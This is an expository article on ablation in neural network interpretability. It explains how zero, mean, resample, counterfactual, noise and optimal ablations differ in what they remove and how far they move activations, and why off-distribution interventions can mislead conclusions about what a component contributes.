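# Ablation in neural network interpretability: telling lost content from the size of the disturbance

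## What an ablation is and what is inferred from it

In an ablation, a researcher replaces part of a trained neural network's internal activity with a value that should carry none of its information, lets the network finish its computation, and measures how much worse the output becomes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use ablations to find out which parts of a network matter for which tasks. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, point out that ablation scores also guide the pruning of networks and the automated search for circuits, the small groups of components that produce a particular behaviour. If a score measures something other than a component's contribution, engineers may remove the wrong components.

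The term "ablation" comes from biology. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces it to Allen Newell, who in 1975 applied it to removing a system's components one by one and testing what remains. The word now has two meanings in machine learning. Most papers that introduce a new method contain an "ablation study", in which the developers change or leave out a design choice, train the network again, and compare the two trained networks. *AblationBench* (2025) describes the aim as attributing a method's performance to its major components. Interpretability researchers instead disable part of a single trained network without retraining it.

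Removing a component before training can give very different results from damaging it in a finished network. DETR is a transformer that locates and labels objects in images, and its encoder is the half that processes the image. When DETR's developers left out all the encoder blocks before training, average precision fell by 3.9 points. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) zeroed a random half of the weights that feed the encoder's attention layers in the finished DETR, and the score for locating objects fell by 39 points. Based on the developers' results, they had expected the encoder's attention to be the least sensitive of the main parts they tested, but it was the most sensitive. The two scores are different metrics, so 3.9 and 39 are not directly comparable. Still, a network trained without an encoder can learn to do without one, while a finished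 network that loses half of those weights has no chance to adapt.

Hütten and colleagues zeroed weights, the fixed numbers a network learns in training. Most interpretability work instead changes activations, the numbers a network computes for each input.

### What a transformer computes

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words in a language model and square patches in an image model. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a series of blocks. An activation is the vector the network computes at one place for one input, such as the output of the third block at the tenth token.

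A block leaves the vector it receives in place and adds its own output to it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + x_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is a token's vector before block $\ell$, and $x_\ell$ is what the block computes from it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. All later blocks read from it, so a change at one block reaches every block after it. Within a block, an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, add to the stream in turn.

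Attention is a weighted average over tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output for token $i$ is then

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. In an image model the sum usually runs over all tokens, in most language models over the current token and the earlier ones. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1, so the tokens compete for a fixed total. Suppose three tokens have scores (the quantities inside the exponential) of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an intervention raises the third score to 2, the first token's weight drops to 0.42, although nothing about the first token has changed.

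An attention layer computes several of these averages in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines the results with another matrix. Each parallel computation is called a head. Kadem and Zheng (2026) observe in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that this modular layout lets a researcher disable one head while the others keep working.

The last ingredient is layer normalisation. Before an attention layer or feed-forward network reads a token's vector, the transformer subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned gain $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ to each entry:

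$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Doubling every entry of $h$ leaves the result the same. The result depends on the sizes of the entries relative to one another, so a disturbance of a given length changes it more when $h$ is short. Researchers therefore usually state the size of a disturbance as a fraction of the length of $h$.

### One ablation from start to finish

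*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) reports ablations on DINOv3, an image model trained on unlabelled pictures. The smaller version tested has 12 blocks and uses vectors of 384 numbers. It divides a picture into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, giving 196 patch tokens, and adds four "register" tokens and one token that summarises the whole picture. The registers don't correspond to any region of the picture. The model learns to use them for information about the whole picture that would otherwise end up in some of the patch tokens.

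In the test, a linear classifier used the model's final features to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. With the model intact, the classifier was right on 62.0% of the test images.

Parodi and colleagues made the replacement with forward hooks. A forward hook is a short function that the software runs whenever a chosen part of the network finishes its work during the forward pass, the computation from input to output. From block 1 onwards, the hook overwrote the four register vectors in each block's output with zeros and passed the result to the next block. The weights stayed the same, and the hook did not directly change any other token.

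Zeroing the registers lowered accuracy by 36.6 percentage points, to 25.4%. Zeroing four randomly chosen patch tokens instead lowered it by at most one point. These results make the registers look indispensable.

The same procedure works on the output of a whole block or a single head, and there the arithmetic shows something that the word "removal" hides. Write $r$ for the replacement value and $\Delta = r - x$ for the perturbation, the difference between the replacement value and the original activation. After the ablation the residual stream holds

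$$h + r = (h + x) + \Delta$$

which is the natural state plus a perturbation. Every removal is also an addition. Kousar and Zia ablated blocks in this way in MambaVision-T, an image classifier that combines attention blocks with blocks of another design called Mamba. The intact model classified 82.19% of 50,000 ImageNet images correctly. When they replaced the output of one attention block by its average over a set of reference images, accuracy fell by 1.13 points, to 81.06%. That was the largest loss among the 12 blocks they tested, and the smallest was 0.08 points.

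Researchers ablate a component by replacing its activation with zero, an average, random noise, an optimised constant, or the activation that the same component produced on a different input. The last option is close to activation patching, in which a researcher saves an activation from one run of a model, inserts it into another run, and observes the output. The mechanics of ablation and patching are often identical, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) distinguishes them by purpose, with patching meant to change an activation to some other value and ablation meant to delete it. Researchers typically use patching to test whether an activation from one prompt can carry that prompt's answer over to another.

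### The inference in four premises

The usual reading of an ablation is short. According to *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025), a neuron is causally important for a task if ablating it significantly harms performance on that task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for ablated layers, treats the loss of performance as a reasonable definition of importance. As a definition this does no harm. The difficulty starts when a researcher goes on to conclude that the network was using the component's content, meaning the information that its activation carries. That conclusion needs more than the measured loss:

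1. Performance falls when the researcher replaces the component's activation.
2. The replacement removed the component's information and changed nothing else.
3. The rest of the network handles the altered state as it handles natural ones.
4. Another disturbance of the same size at the same place would have done less harm.

Conclusion: the network relies on that component's content.

Premise 1, the measurement, is rarely in doubt. For the registers, the 95% interval around the loss ran from 34.8 to 38.3 points. The ablation alone does not test any of the other three premises.

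Premise 2 fails when the replacement value acts as a misleading signal. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), call this kind of damage "spoofing" to distinguish it from the deletion of information. Zero is a likely source of spoofing because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. Premise 3 fails when the altered state is off-distribution, meaning unlike the activations the network produces on natural inputs. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes how zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task could still disrupt relevant components in later layers, because they all share one residual stream. Premise 4 fails when the network is so fragile at the point of ablation that any perturbation of the same length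 does about as much damage. Kousar and Zia found this for most MambaVision blocks when they scrambled each perturbation while keeping its length.

The register experiment shows that the conclusion can be badly wrong even when premise 1 holds. Parodi and colleagues repeated it with each layer's average register activations instead of zeros. An average over thousands of images contains nothing specific to the image being processed, yet accuracy was 62.1%, within a tenth of a point of the intact model's. The model therefore did not depend on the image-specific information in its registers for this task, and the 36.6-point loss from zeroing them had some other cause.

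If a premise fails, the conclusion loses its support but may still be true. A component may sit where the network is easily disrupted and also carry information that the network uses. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to compare the ablation with another disturbance, and the result can depend on which disturbance they choose.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tests two explanations of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Many researchers had credited this ability to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. A rival explanation credited function vector heads, whose activations encode the task itself. Yin and Steinhardt ablated both kinds in 12 models by replacing each head's output with its average, and compared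 the damage with that from ablating randomly chosen heads. Ablating induction heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads did. But heads that score high as one kind also tend to score high as the other, so Yin and Steinhardt also ablated each kind while sparing the strongest heads of the other. With the top 2% of function vector heads spared, ablating induction heads did little more damage than ablating random ones in models above a billion parameters. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

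Random heads are a less closely matched comparison than premise 4 requires. They are elsewhere in the network, and replacing them may change the residual stream by a different amount. The experiment is therefore good evidence for how the two kinds of head rank, but weaker evidence for how much of either loss came from missing content.

### Lesions in the brain

Neuroscientists face the same problem in lesion studies, where they damage or silence a brain region, look for a deficit in behaviour, and assign the lost function to that region. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats ablations of neural networks as the same kind of intervention. But a brain region can also stop working properly because it no longer receives input from a damaged one, an effect that neurologists call diaschisis. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) shows how this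 can mislead researchers. In rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, silencing part of the motor cortex with a drug severely disrupted the skill, although rats whose motor cortex had been destroyed five to ten days earlier could still perform it. In zebra finches, silencing an area called Nif severely disrupted courtship song, but birds with Nif permanently destroyed sang almost normally two days later. Recordings from HVC, a song area that receives input from Nif, showed that losing Nif disrupted HVC's own activity, which then recovered within days and without practice. Sudden silencing had therefore made Nif look necessary for a song that the birds could produce without it. An ablated network resembles the silenced brain more than the recovered one, because its weights stay fixed and the later layers cannot readjust.

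## What each replacement value removes, and how far it moves the activation

Premise 2 holds if the replacement removes the component's information and changes nothing else. No replacement value does exactly that, and the common choices differ in what they remove and how far they move the activation from its natural value.

### The replacement values

GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. They have taken GPT-2's solution apart in such detail that the task now serves as a standard test for new methods. Suppose a researcher wants to know what one attention head contributes to the answer. The researcher could put any of these in place of the head's output:

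- Zero ablation: a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation: the head's average output over a reference set of prompts.
- Resample ablation: the head's output on another prompt, drawn at random from the same set.
- Counterfactual ablation: the head's output on a prompt that matches the original in everything except the information under study. Here the researcher would keep the sentence and change the names.
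- Gaussian-noise ablation: the original output plus random numbers from a normal distribution.
- Optimal ablation: one fixed vector, the same for every prompt, which the researcher finds by searching for the vector that does the least damage.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input, and partial if it may depend on the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total. Counterfactual ablation is partial because the altered prompt still mentions the store and the apple, and the head's output may carry that information forward. Someone must also design the altered prompts for each task, which may be impossible for more general behaviours.

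Adding noise also removes only part of the content, because the original activation is still in the sum. In causal tracing, a method for finding where a language model stores facts, researchers add noise to the vectors of the words that name a sentence's subject, such as "Eiffel Tower". The noise has three times the natural standard deviation of each entry, so the correlation between an entry's original and noisy values is 1/√10, or about 0.32. Li and Janson compared this with substituting a constant vector in GPT-2 XL. The intact model gave the correct answer an average probability of 30.6%. Noise lowered this to 12.3%, and the constant lowered it to 8.7%, even though Li and Janson had tuned the constant to limit the damage. Noise probably did less damage because it left some information about the subject.

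### Two senses of content

Under mean ablation, the head still adds its average output to the residual stream on every prompt. Write $x$ for the activation, $\mu$ for its mean over the reference set, and $\delta$ for the deviation on a particular input:

$$x = \mu + \delta$$

Zero ablation removes both $\mu$ and $\delta$, while mean ablation removes only $\delta$. In *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in language models trained to reason, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) use this split to explain why the two methods measure different kinds of importance.

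"Content" can therefore mean two things. Input-specific content is the information $\delta$ carries to later layers about the current input. Constant content is $\mu$, which is the same for every input and works like a bias term. The network has learned to rely on this offset and may fail without it, even though it carries no information about the input. When zeroing a component does great harm but replacing it with its mean does none, one researcher may call the component essential and another irrelevant, and both can be right in the sense they mean. This is the case for the register tokens, where the two results settle only whether the input-specific content matters.

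Which part of the activation counts as constant depends on the reference set. An average over prompts from a single task keeps everything those prompts share, including the task itself. A head that only signals which task the model is doing would look dispensable under such an average, but might look important under an average over ordinary text. In the sentence about Mary and John, the names always fall at the same positions, so averaging separately at each token position preserves the layout of the sentence, while averaging over all positions mixes the positions together. A report of a mean ablation should therefore specify which prompts the average covers and whether it was taken separately at each position.

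### The expected size of the perturbation

The same split gives the size of the perturbation $\Delta$. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of $x$. Its trace, $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, is the sum of the variances of the entries, which equals the average of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. For any constant replacement $c$,

$$\Delta = c - x = (c - \mu) - \delta$$

and the average squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 = \lVert c-\mu\rVert^2 - 2\,(c-\mu)\cdot\mathbb{E}[\delta] + \mathbb{E}\lVert\delta\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \lVert c-\mu\rVert^2$$

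The middle term vanishes because the deviations average to zero. Zero ablation sets $c = 0$, which gives $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma$. Mean ablation sets $c = \mu$, which gives $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, the smallest value possible for any constant $c$.

In resample ablation the replacement is $\mu + \delta'$, where $\delta'$ comes from an unrelated input. The means cancel, so $\Delta = \delta' - \delta$. The two deviations are independent and each contributes its own variance:

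$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2 = 2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$$

The root-mean-square length of the perturbation is thus √2 times that of mean ablation. Counterfactual ablation replaces the unrelated input with a similar one, so $\delta'$ and $\delta$ tend to point the same way. If the altered prompts have the same mean and covariance as the originals, the expected squared length of the perturbation is $2(1-\rho)\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, where $\rho = \mathbb{E}[\delta'\cdot\delta]/\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ measures their similarity. When $\rho$ exceeds one half, this is less than for mean ablation. Adding noise with three times the activation's standard deviation gives $9\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$.

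The table shows what each replacement value removes and how far it moves the activation for two invented components. One produces almost the same vector on every input, and the other produces vectors that vary a great deal around a mean vector with a small norm.

| Replacement | Expected squared perturbation | Nearly constant: $\lVert\mu\rVert = 10$, $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma = 1$ | Highly variable: $\lVert\mu\rVert = 1$, $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma = 100$ |
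|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ | 101 | 101 |
| Mean | $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ | 1 | 100 |
| Resample | $2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ | 2 | 200 |
| Counterfactual with $\rho = 0.8$ | $0.4\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ | 0.4 | 40 |
| Added noise, three standard deviations | $9\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ | 9 | 900 |

Zeroing moves both activations by about 10 units. For the nearly constant component, 99% of the squared distance comes from the mean, so mean ablation moves the activation only a tenth as far. For the variable component, zero ablation and mean ablation are almost the same operation. Zero ablation can therefore give two components equal scores even if one has a hundred times as much input-specific variance as the other.

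The formulas also imply that resampling moves the activation further than zeroing does whenever $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ exceeds $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, that is, when the component's total variance is greater than the squared length of its mean.

Mean ablation avoids setting the activation to zero, but it doesn't separate the effect of lost content from the effect of the disturbance's size. It removes $\delta$, the activation's deviation from its mean, so the perturbation is exactly $-\delta$. Ablating a component with more input-specific variance therefore removes more content and also moves the activation further, especially on inputs where the component does something unusual. A large loss under mean ablation is good evidence that the mean alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show whether the network relied on the information in $\delta$ or whether any perturbation of that length would have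 done as much damage.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start from the question of how well the model could have done on a task without the component. Suppose two total ablations both remove all information about the input, and one of them does more damage. The additional damage can't come from missing information, since the same information is missing in both cases. They conclude that importance should be the smallest damage any total ablation can do, and they define the optimal constant as

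$$c^* = \arg\min_c \; \mathbb{E}\big[D(p_c,\, p)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the intact model's probability distribution over answers, $p_c$ is its distribution when $c$ replaces the activation, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The average is over inputs from the task. No formula gives $c^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the method also used to train the networks.

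A single constant is enough to minimize the damage from total ablation. If the replacement is drawn at random, as in resampling, the damage is the average of what each value would cause if used as a constant. That average can't be lower than the damage from the best constant.

Li and Janson use the optimal constant to separate deletion from spoofing, the damage done by a misleading replacement. The replacement may make the model process the input as if it were a different one, for example when a resampled head supplies a name from another sentence. It may also conflict with signals from the rest of the network, producing a combination that never occurred in training. All total ablations delete the same information, so any damage beyond that of the optimal constant must be spoofing. The optimal constant may itself cause some spoofing, because every available vector might act as a signal in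 later layers.

Li and Janson ablated each attention head and feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small with each method and measured the damage to indirect object identification. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By their accounting, spoofing made up at least 89%, 82% and 67% of the damage from these three older methods, respectively. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to counterfactual ablation's, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

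Optimal ablation does less damage than mean ablation, even though it moves the activation at least as far on average. It replaces the activation with a constant $c^*$, so its expected squared perturbation is $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \lVert c^*-\mu\rVert^2$, compared with $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ for mean ablation. For the median component, optimal ablation did a third of the damage that mean ablation did.

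For example, suppose the activation is a single number that is 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 10 on the tenth. Suppose also that the damage on each input is the squared perturbation times a sensitivity, which is 9 on the common inputs and 1 on the rare one.

| Replacement | Expected squared perturbation | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (1) | 9 | 16.2 |
| Zero | 10 | 10 |
| Best constant (0.12) | 9.8 | 9.9 |
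| Resample | 18 | 90 |

Replacing the activation with its mean changes it slightly on every common input, where the network is most sensitive. Zero leaves the activation unchanged on those inputs. The best constant is the average activation weighted by the network's sensitivity on each input, so it is close to zero. Resampling doubles the squared perturbation compared with the mean but does more than five times the damage, because it occasionally substitutes a 10 on an input where the network is most sensitive.

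The example also shows that zeroing isn't always the cruder choice. A component that is inactive on most inputs may have zero as its usual value. Networks trained with dropout, a technique that sets random activations to zero during training, learn to treat zero as the absence of information from a component. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation would measure deletion accurately in such a network. They don't recommend retraining a model with dropout to study it, because retraining produces a different model and dropout encourages redundancy among components.

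Optimal ablation can't detect constant content, because the search can keep any constant the network needs. Li and Janson also tune $c^*$ on the task, so it can carry information about the task even though it is the same for every input. This may hardly matter when a researcher ablates one head. But when a researcher tests a circuit by ablating everything outside it, the tuned constants amount to a large set of newly trained biases, which could supply some of the performance credited to the circuit.

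### When the choice changes the result

Researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour when they ablate everything else. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* showed in 2024 that these scores depend heavily on details of the ablation. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, from the same year, Li and Janson searched for the best circuits under four replacement values. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the indirect object identification task, the loss with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling.

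Resampling was thus the most damaging of the four methods, as one might expect, since it moves activations further than averaging does and inserts another sentence's names. But for the median single component in the same model and task, zeroing was more damaging. It did about nine times as much harm as the optimal constant, while resampling did five or six times as much.

The choice of replacement value also affected how a circuit that researchers had worked out by hand compared with circuits found by computer search. Under the three older methods, the search found circuits with fewer connections and a loss 84–85% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-made one had a loss only 29% lower. Li and Janson take this as support for their method, since the researchers had studied the mechanism closely and probably included the parts that matter. The argument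 is reasonable, but it depends on the hand-made circuit being good, which is what a faithfulness score should test.

In causal tracing, the replacement value changes where a fact appears to be stored. Researchers damage the subject of a sentence, then restore the original activations at one place and measure how much of the lost probability returns. When an optimal constant replaced the subject, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 of GPT-2 XL at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five attention layers at that token recovered more than 20.2%. But for groups centred on layers 15 to 23, noise gave the higher recovery, averaging 7.0% compared with 1.7% for the constant. The effect with noise was modest and spread over many layers, rather than concentrated in a few as it was with the constant.

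Zero and mean ablation can give effects of opposite sign. A small 2026 experiment on Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few "features" that people can often interpret. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a word or phrase. Zeroing the output of attention head 3 in layer 12 reduced this feature by 57%, which suggested that the head was activating it, but replacing the output with its mean raised the feature by 7%.

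A simple explanation is that the head's constant part helps keep the feature above its threshold. The autoencoder read the residual stream at the end of the same layer, so only one feed-forward network was between the head and the feature. Removing the constant part could therefore lower the feature on every prompt, even if the head did nothing to detect repetition. The experiment doesn't rule out that the zero vector disrupted the network in a less predictable way. It covered one layer of one model, and the two methods agreed on another feature, which fell by about 30% under both when head 6 was ablated.

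Much broader evidence suggests that zeroing and mean replacement give similar results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* covers five language models and six tasks, including two-digit addition, logic and multiple-choice science questions. Its main experiments zero all the components of a circuit at once. An appendix repeats them with means taken at each token position over altered versions of the task's prompts. For circuits made of heads and feed-forward layers, the accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 across 180 combinations of model, task and circuit.

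The paper's main conclusion about these circuits also held under both replacement values. Ablating the circuit for one task harmed that task about as much as ablating the circuit for another. With circuits chosen by the EAP-IG method, the average difference was 0.7 percentage points under zeroing and 1.6 under averaging.

For circuits of single feed-forward neurons, the two methods agreed less closely, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.80 depending on how the neurons were selected. The paper measures a circuit's necessity as how much more accuracy the model loses when the circuit is ablated than when a random set of equally many units is, divided by the intact accuracy. Using means instead of zeros lowered the necessity of neuron circuits selected with a method called RelP from 0.48 to 0.39 in one version of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.49 to 0.36 in another. Mean ablation also made neuron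 circuits look more specific to their tasks. For circuits selected with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit harmed performance by 29.4 points more than ablating other circuits when zeros were used, and by 36.1 points more when means were used.

These results are compatible with the large disagreements over single components, because a correlation measures whether two methods put the cases in a similar order, and it stays high even if one method does twice as much damage in every case. The ablations were also very large. A typical EAP-IG circuit in Gemma 2 2B contained more than 20 of the model's 26 feed-forward layers, and a network that has lost most of those layers is likely to fail whichever vectors replace them. The paper is therefore good evidence that broad comparisons between circuits hold when means replace zeros, but weaker evidence that zeroing a single head shows what that head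 does.

### The case for zero ablation

Park and colleagues defend zeroing as a test of complete removal. They compared language models before and after training on reasoning problems, and looked for attention heads that had become part of the models' circuits during that training. They then zeroed groups of about five to ten of these heads and measured scores on mathematics competitions and science questions, to see how the models perform without any of the heads' output, including its constant part.

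Park and colleagues also had a practical reason for using zeros. Mean ablation needs a reference set that resembles the prompt, and competition problems vary too much in length, subject and stage of reasoning for any average to fit them well. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they mean-ablated five "reasoning heads" and, separately, five heads that belonged only to the circuits of the model before reasoning training. Both ablations lowered the score on the AMC, an American mathematics competition, from about 60 to about 50. Because mean ablation did not distinguish the two groups, they used zeros in the main experiments.

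The reference set does pose a difficulty, but the failure to distinguish the two groups of heads is a weak reason to prefer zeros. The experiment was partly meant to find out whether the groups differ in importance, so a method that finds no difference may be correct. In the main experiment on the same model, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the AMC score from 66.2 to 59.0, and zeroing the older model's heads lowered it to 53.0. Zeroing did distinguish the groups, but the larger loss came from the heads that were supposed to matter less for reasoning.

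Park and colleagues also zeroed a third group of heads, from circuits for TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then scored zero on all four benchmarks, three of them in mathematics. The heads might support something that every task requires, or the model might have stopped producing coherent text because zeroing them removed a large constant from its residual stream. Replacing their outputs with the mean outputs would help to distinguish these explanations. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing any of the three groups raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, from 40.0 to at least 50.0.

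Park and colleagues treat a large loss from zeroing only as evidence that the model depends on the heads under complete removal, not as a faithful estimate of what the heads compute. Zero ablation is a legitimate test for that purpose, and it is the right one for an engineer who intends to delete a head without replacing it. Few engineers would have to do that, because they can add the head's average output to a bias term with almost no extra computation. Li and Janson point to pruning methods that do something similar by replacing a block with a trained constant. For an engineer using such a method, the loss from zeroing overstates how much performance would suffer from removing any head whose main contribution is constant.

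## Activations the network never produces on its own

Premise 3 is that the rest of the network handles the altered state as it handles natural ones. Training prepares a network only for the activations that its inputs produce. When an intervention replaces them with others, the output may change for reasons unrelated to what the component contributes.

### Off-distribution, off-manifold and large

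The activations that natural inputs produce at one place in a network follow a probability distribution. The support of that distribution is the region where such activations can occur, and an activation outside it is off-distribution. Researchers don't know the support exactly, so they estimate it from a sample and count an activation as off-distribution if it lies much farther from the sample than natural activations do.

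Natural activations usually occupy a small part of the available space, often close to a curved surface with fewer dimensions, called a manifold. An activation that does not lie on the surface is off-manifold. One that lies on it can still be off-distribution if it is in a region that no natural input reaches.

The size of a perturbation does not determine whether the resulting activation is one the network would produce on its own. Suppose a component's natural activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 10, centred on zero, and the current activation is (10, 0). Moving it to (11, 0) is a step of length 1 that leaves the circle. Replacing it with (−10, 0) is a step of length 20 that ends on another natural activation. Mean ablation moves it to the centre, a step of length 10. The mean gives the smallest expected squared perturbation of any constant replacement, but an average of natural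 activations need not resemble any of them, and here it is farther from the circle than any other point inside it.

Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with one the network produces on another input, but there may be no input that produces this activation together with the rest of the network's activations.

### Mixing two natural activations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that such combinations are hard to avoid. In their simplest case, the natural activations of one class fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. A researcher takes two of them, $c + u$ and $c + v$, and builds a patched activation from the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other. Its distance $d$ from the centre satisfies

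$$d^2 = u_1^2 + v_2^2$$

Each term can be as large as $r^2$, so the patched activation can lie as far as $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center of the disc, about 41% farther than the edge.

Suppose the natural activations are spread evenly over a disc centred on (5, 5) with radius 2. Taking the first coordinate from (7, 5) and the second from (5, 7) gives (7, 7), which is 2.83 from the centre and outside the disc. Mixing (6, 5) with (5, 6) in the same way gives (6, 6), which is 1.41 from the centre and inside. About 9.5% of random pairs produce a patched activation outside the disc.

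A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. In any number of dimensions, the only convex regions safe from this kind of mixing are boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, because each coordinate can then take any value in its range whatever the others are. In any other convex region, some values rule out others, so a patch can combine values that never occur together.

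The same reasoning applies to resampling a whole head. If the outputs of a layer's heads are concatenated into one vector, resampling one head replaces some coordinates and keeps the rest. Unless the heads' outputs can occur in every combination, some resamplings will create a state outside the natural region. The proof does not show how often this happens in a real network, or whether later layers react to it.

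### Three methods measured

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move activations in language models. To turn one condition into another, mean-difference patching adds the difference between their average activations. Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to look for directions in activation space that encode a chosen variable, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence, and researchers then patch the activation only along those directions. Grant and colleagues tested Boundless DAS, a version that also learns how many directions to use.

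They tested the first two methods on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 100 contexts at four token positions for mean-difference patching and 2,000 activations for the autoencoder. For Boundless DAS they used 1,000 activations from the model in its original study. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. An intervention should produce an activation close to some natural activation it is meant to imitate, so they collected those natural activations and used their distance from other natural ones as a baseline.

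All three methods exceeded the baseline, although mean-difference patching and DAS are known to produce the intended answers with high accuracy. Grant and colleagues stress that exceeding the baseline doesn't invalidate the methods or their findings. They did not test zero or mean ablation, but there is little reason to expect a vector of zeros to stay closer to the natural distribution than activations from methods designed to insert meaningful ones.

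### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An off-distribution activation matters only if later layers respond to what is unnatural about it. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless when later computation ignores it. If the next layer multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the divergence $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

The directions that a weight matrix $W$ maps to zero form its null space. The last matrix in a GPT-2 small feed-forward layer turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changing the layer's internal activation within that space has no effect on the layer's output. Divergence from the activations the network normally produces can also be harmless outside a null space. If later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, changing it from 3 to 1 makes no difference, even if the network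 never produces a 1 there alongside the rest of the activation.

Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how. It reads four numbers and computes three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

- unit 1: $0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5$
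- unit 2: $h_2 - 0.5$
- unit 3: $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$

The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds this vector to the class B activations.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
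| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean of A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both patches make the network output A, but the first does so entirely through unit 3, which is zero for every natural activation. A researcher who saw only the outputs would conclude that the added vector carries the network's own signal for class A.

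As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched activation to the nearest point among the weighted averages of natural class A activations. The score then drops to zero, which they take to confirm that the divergence caused the effect. The last row of the table gives reason to doubt this test. The nearest point is the mean of class A, which the network doesn't assign to class A either. The test also removes the effect of the second patch, even though that patch worked through unit 1, which natural class A activations use. Keeping an activation within the range of these averages therefore doesn't guarantee natural behaviour, and the same caution applies to mean ablation.

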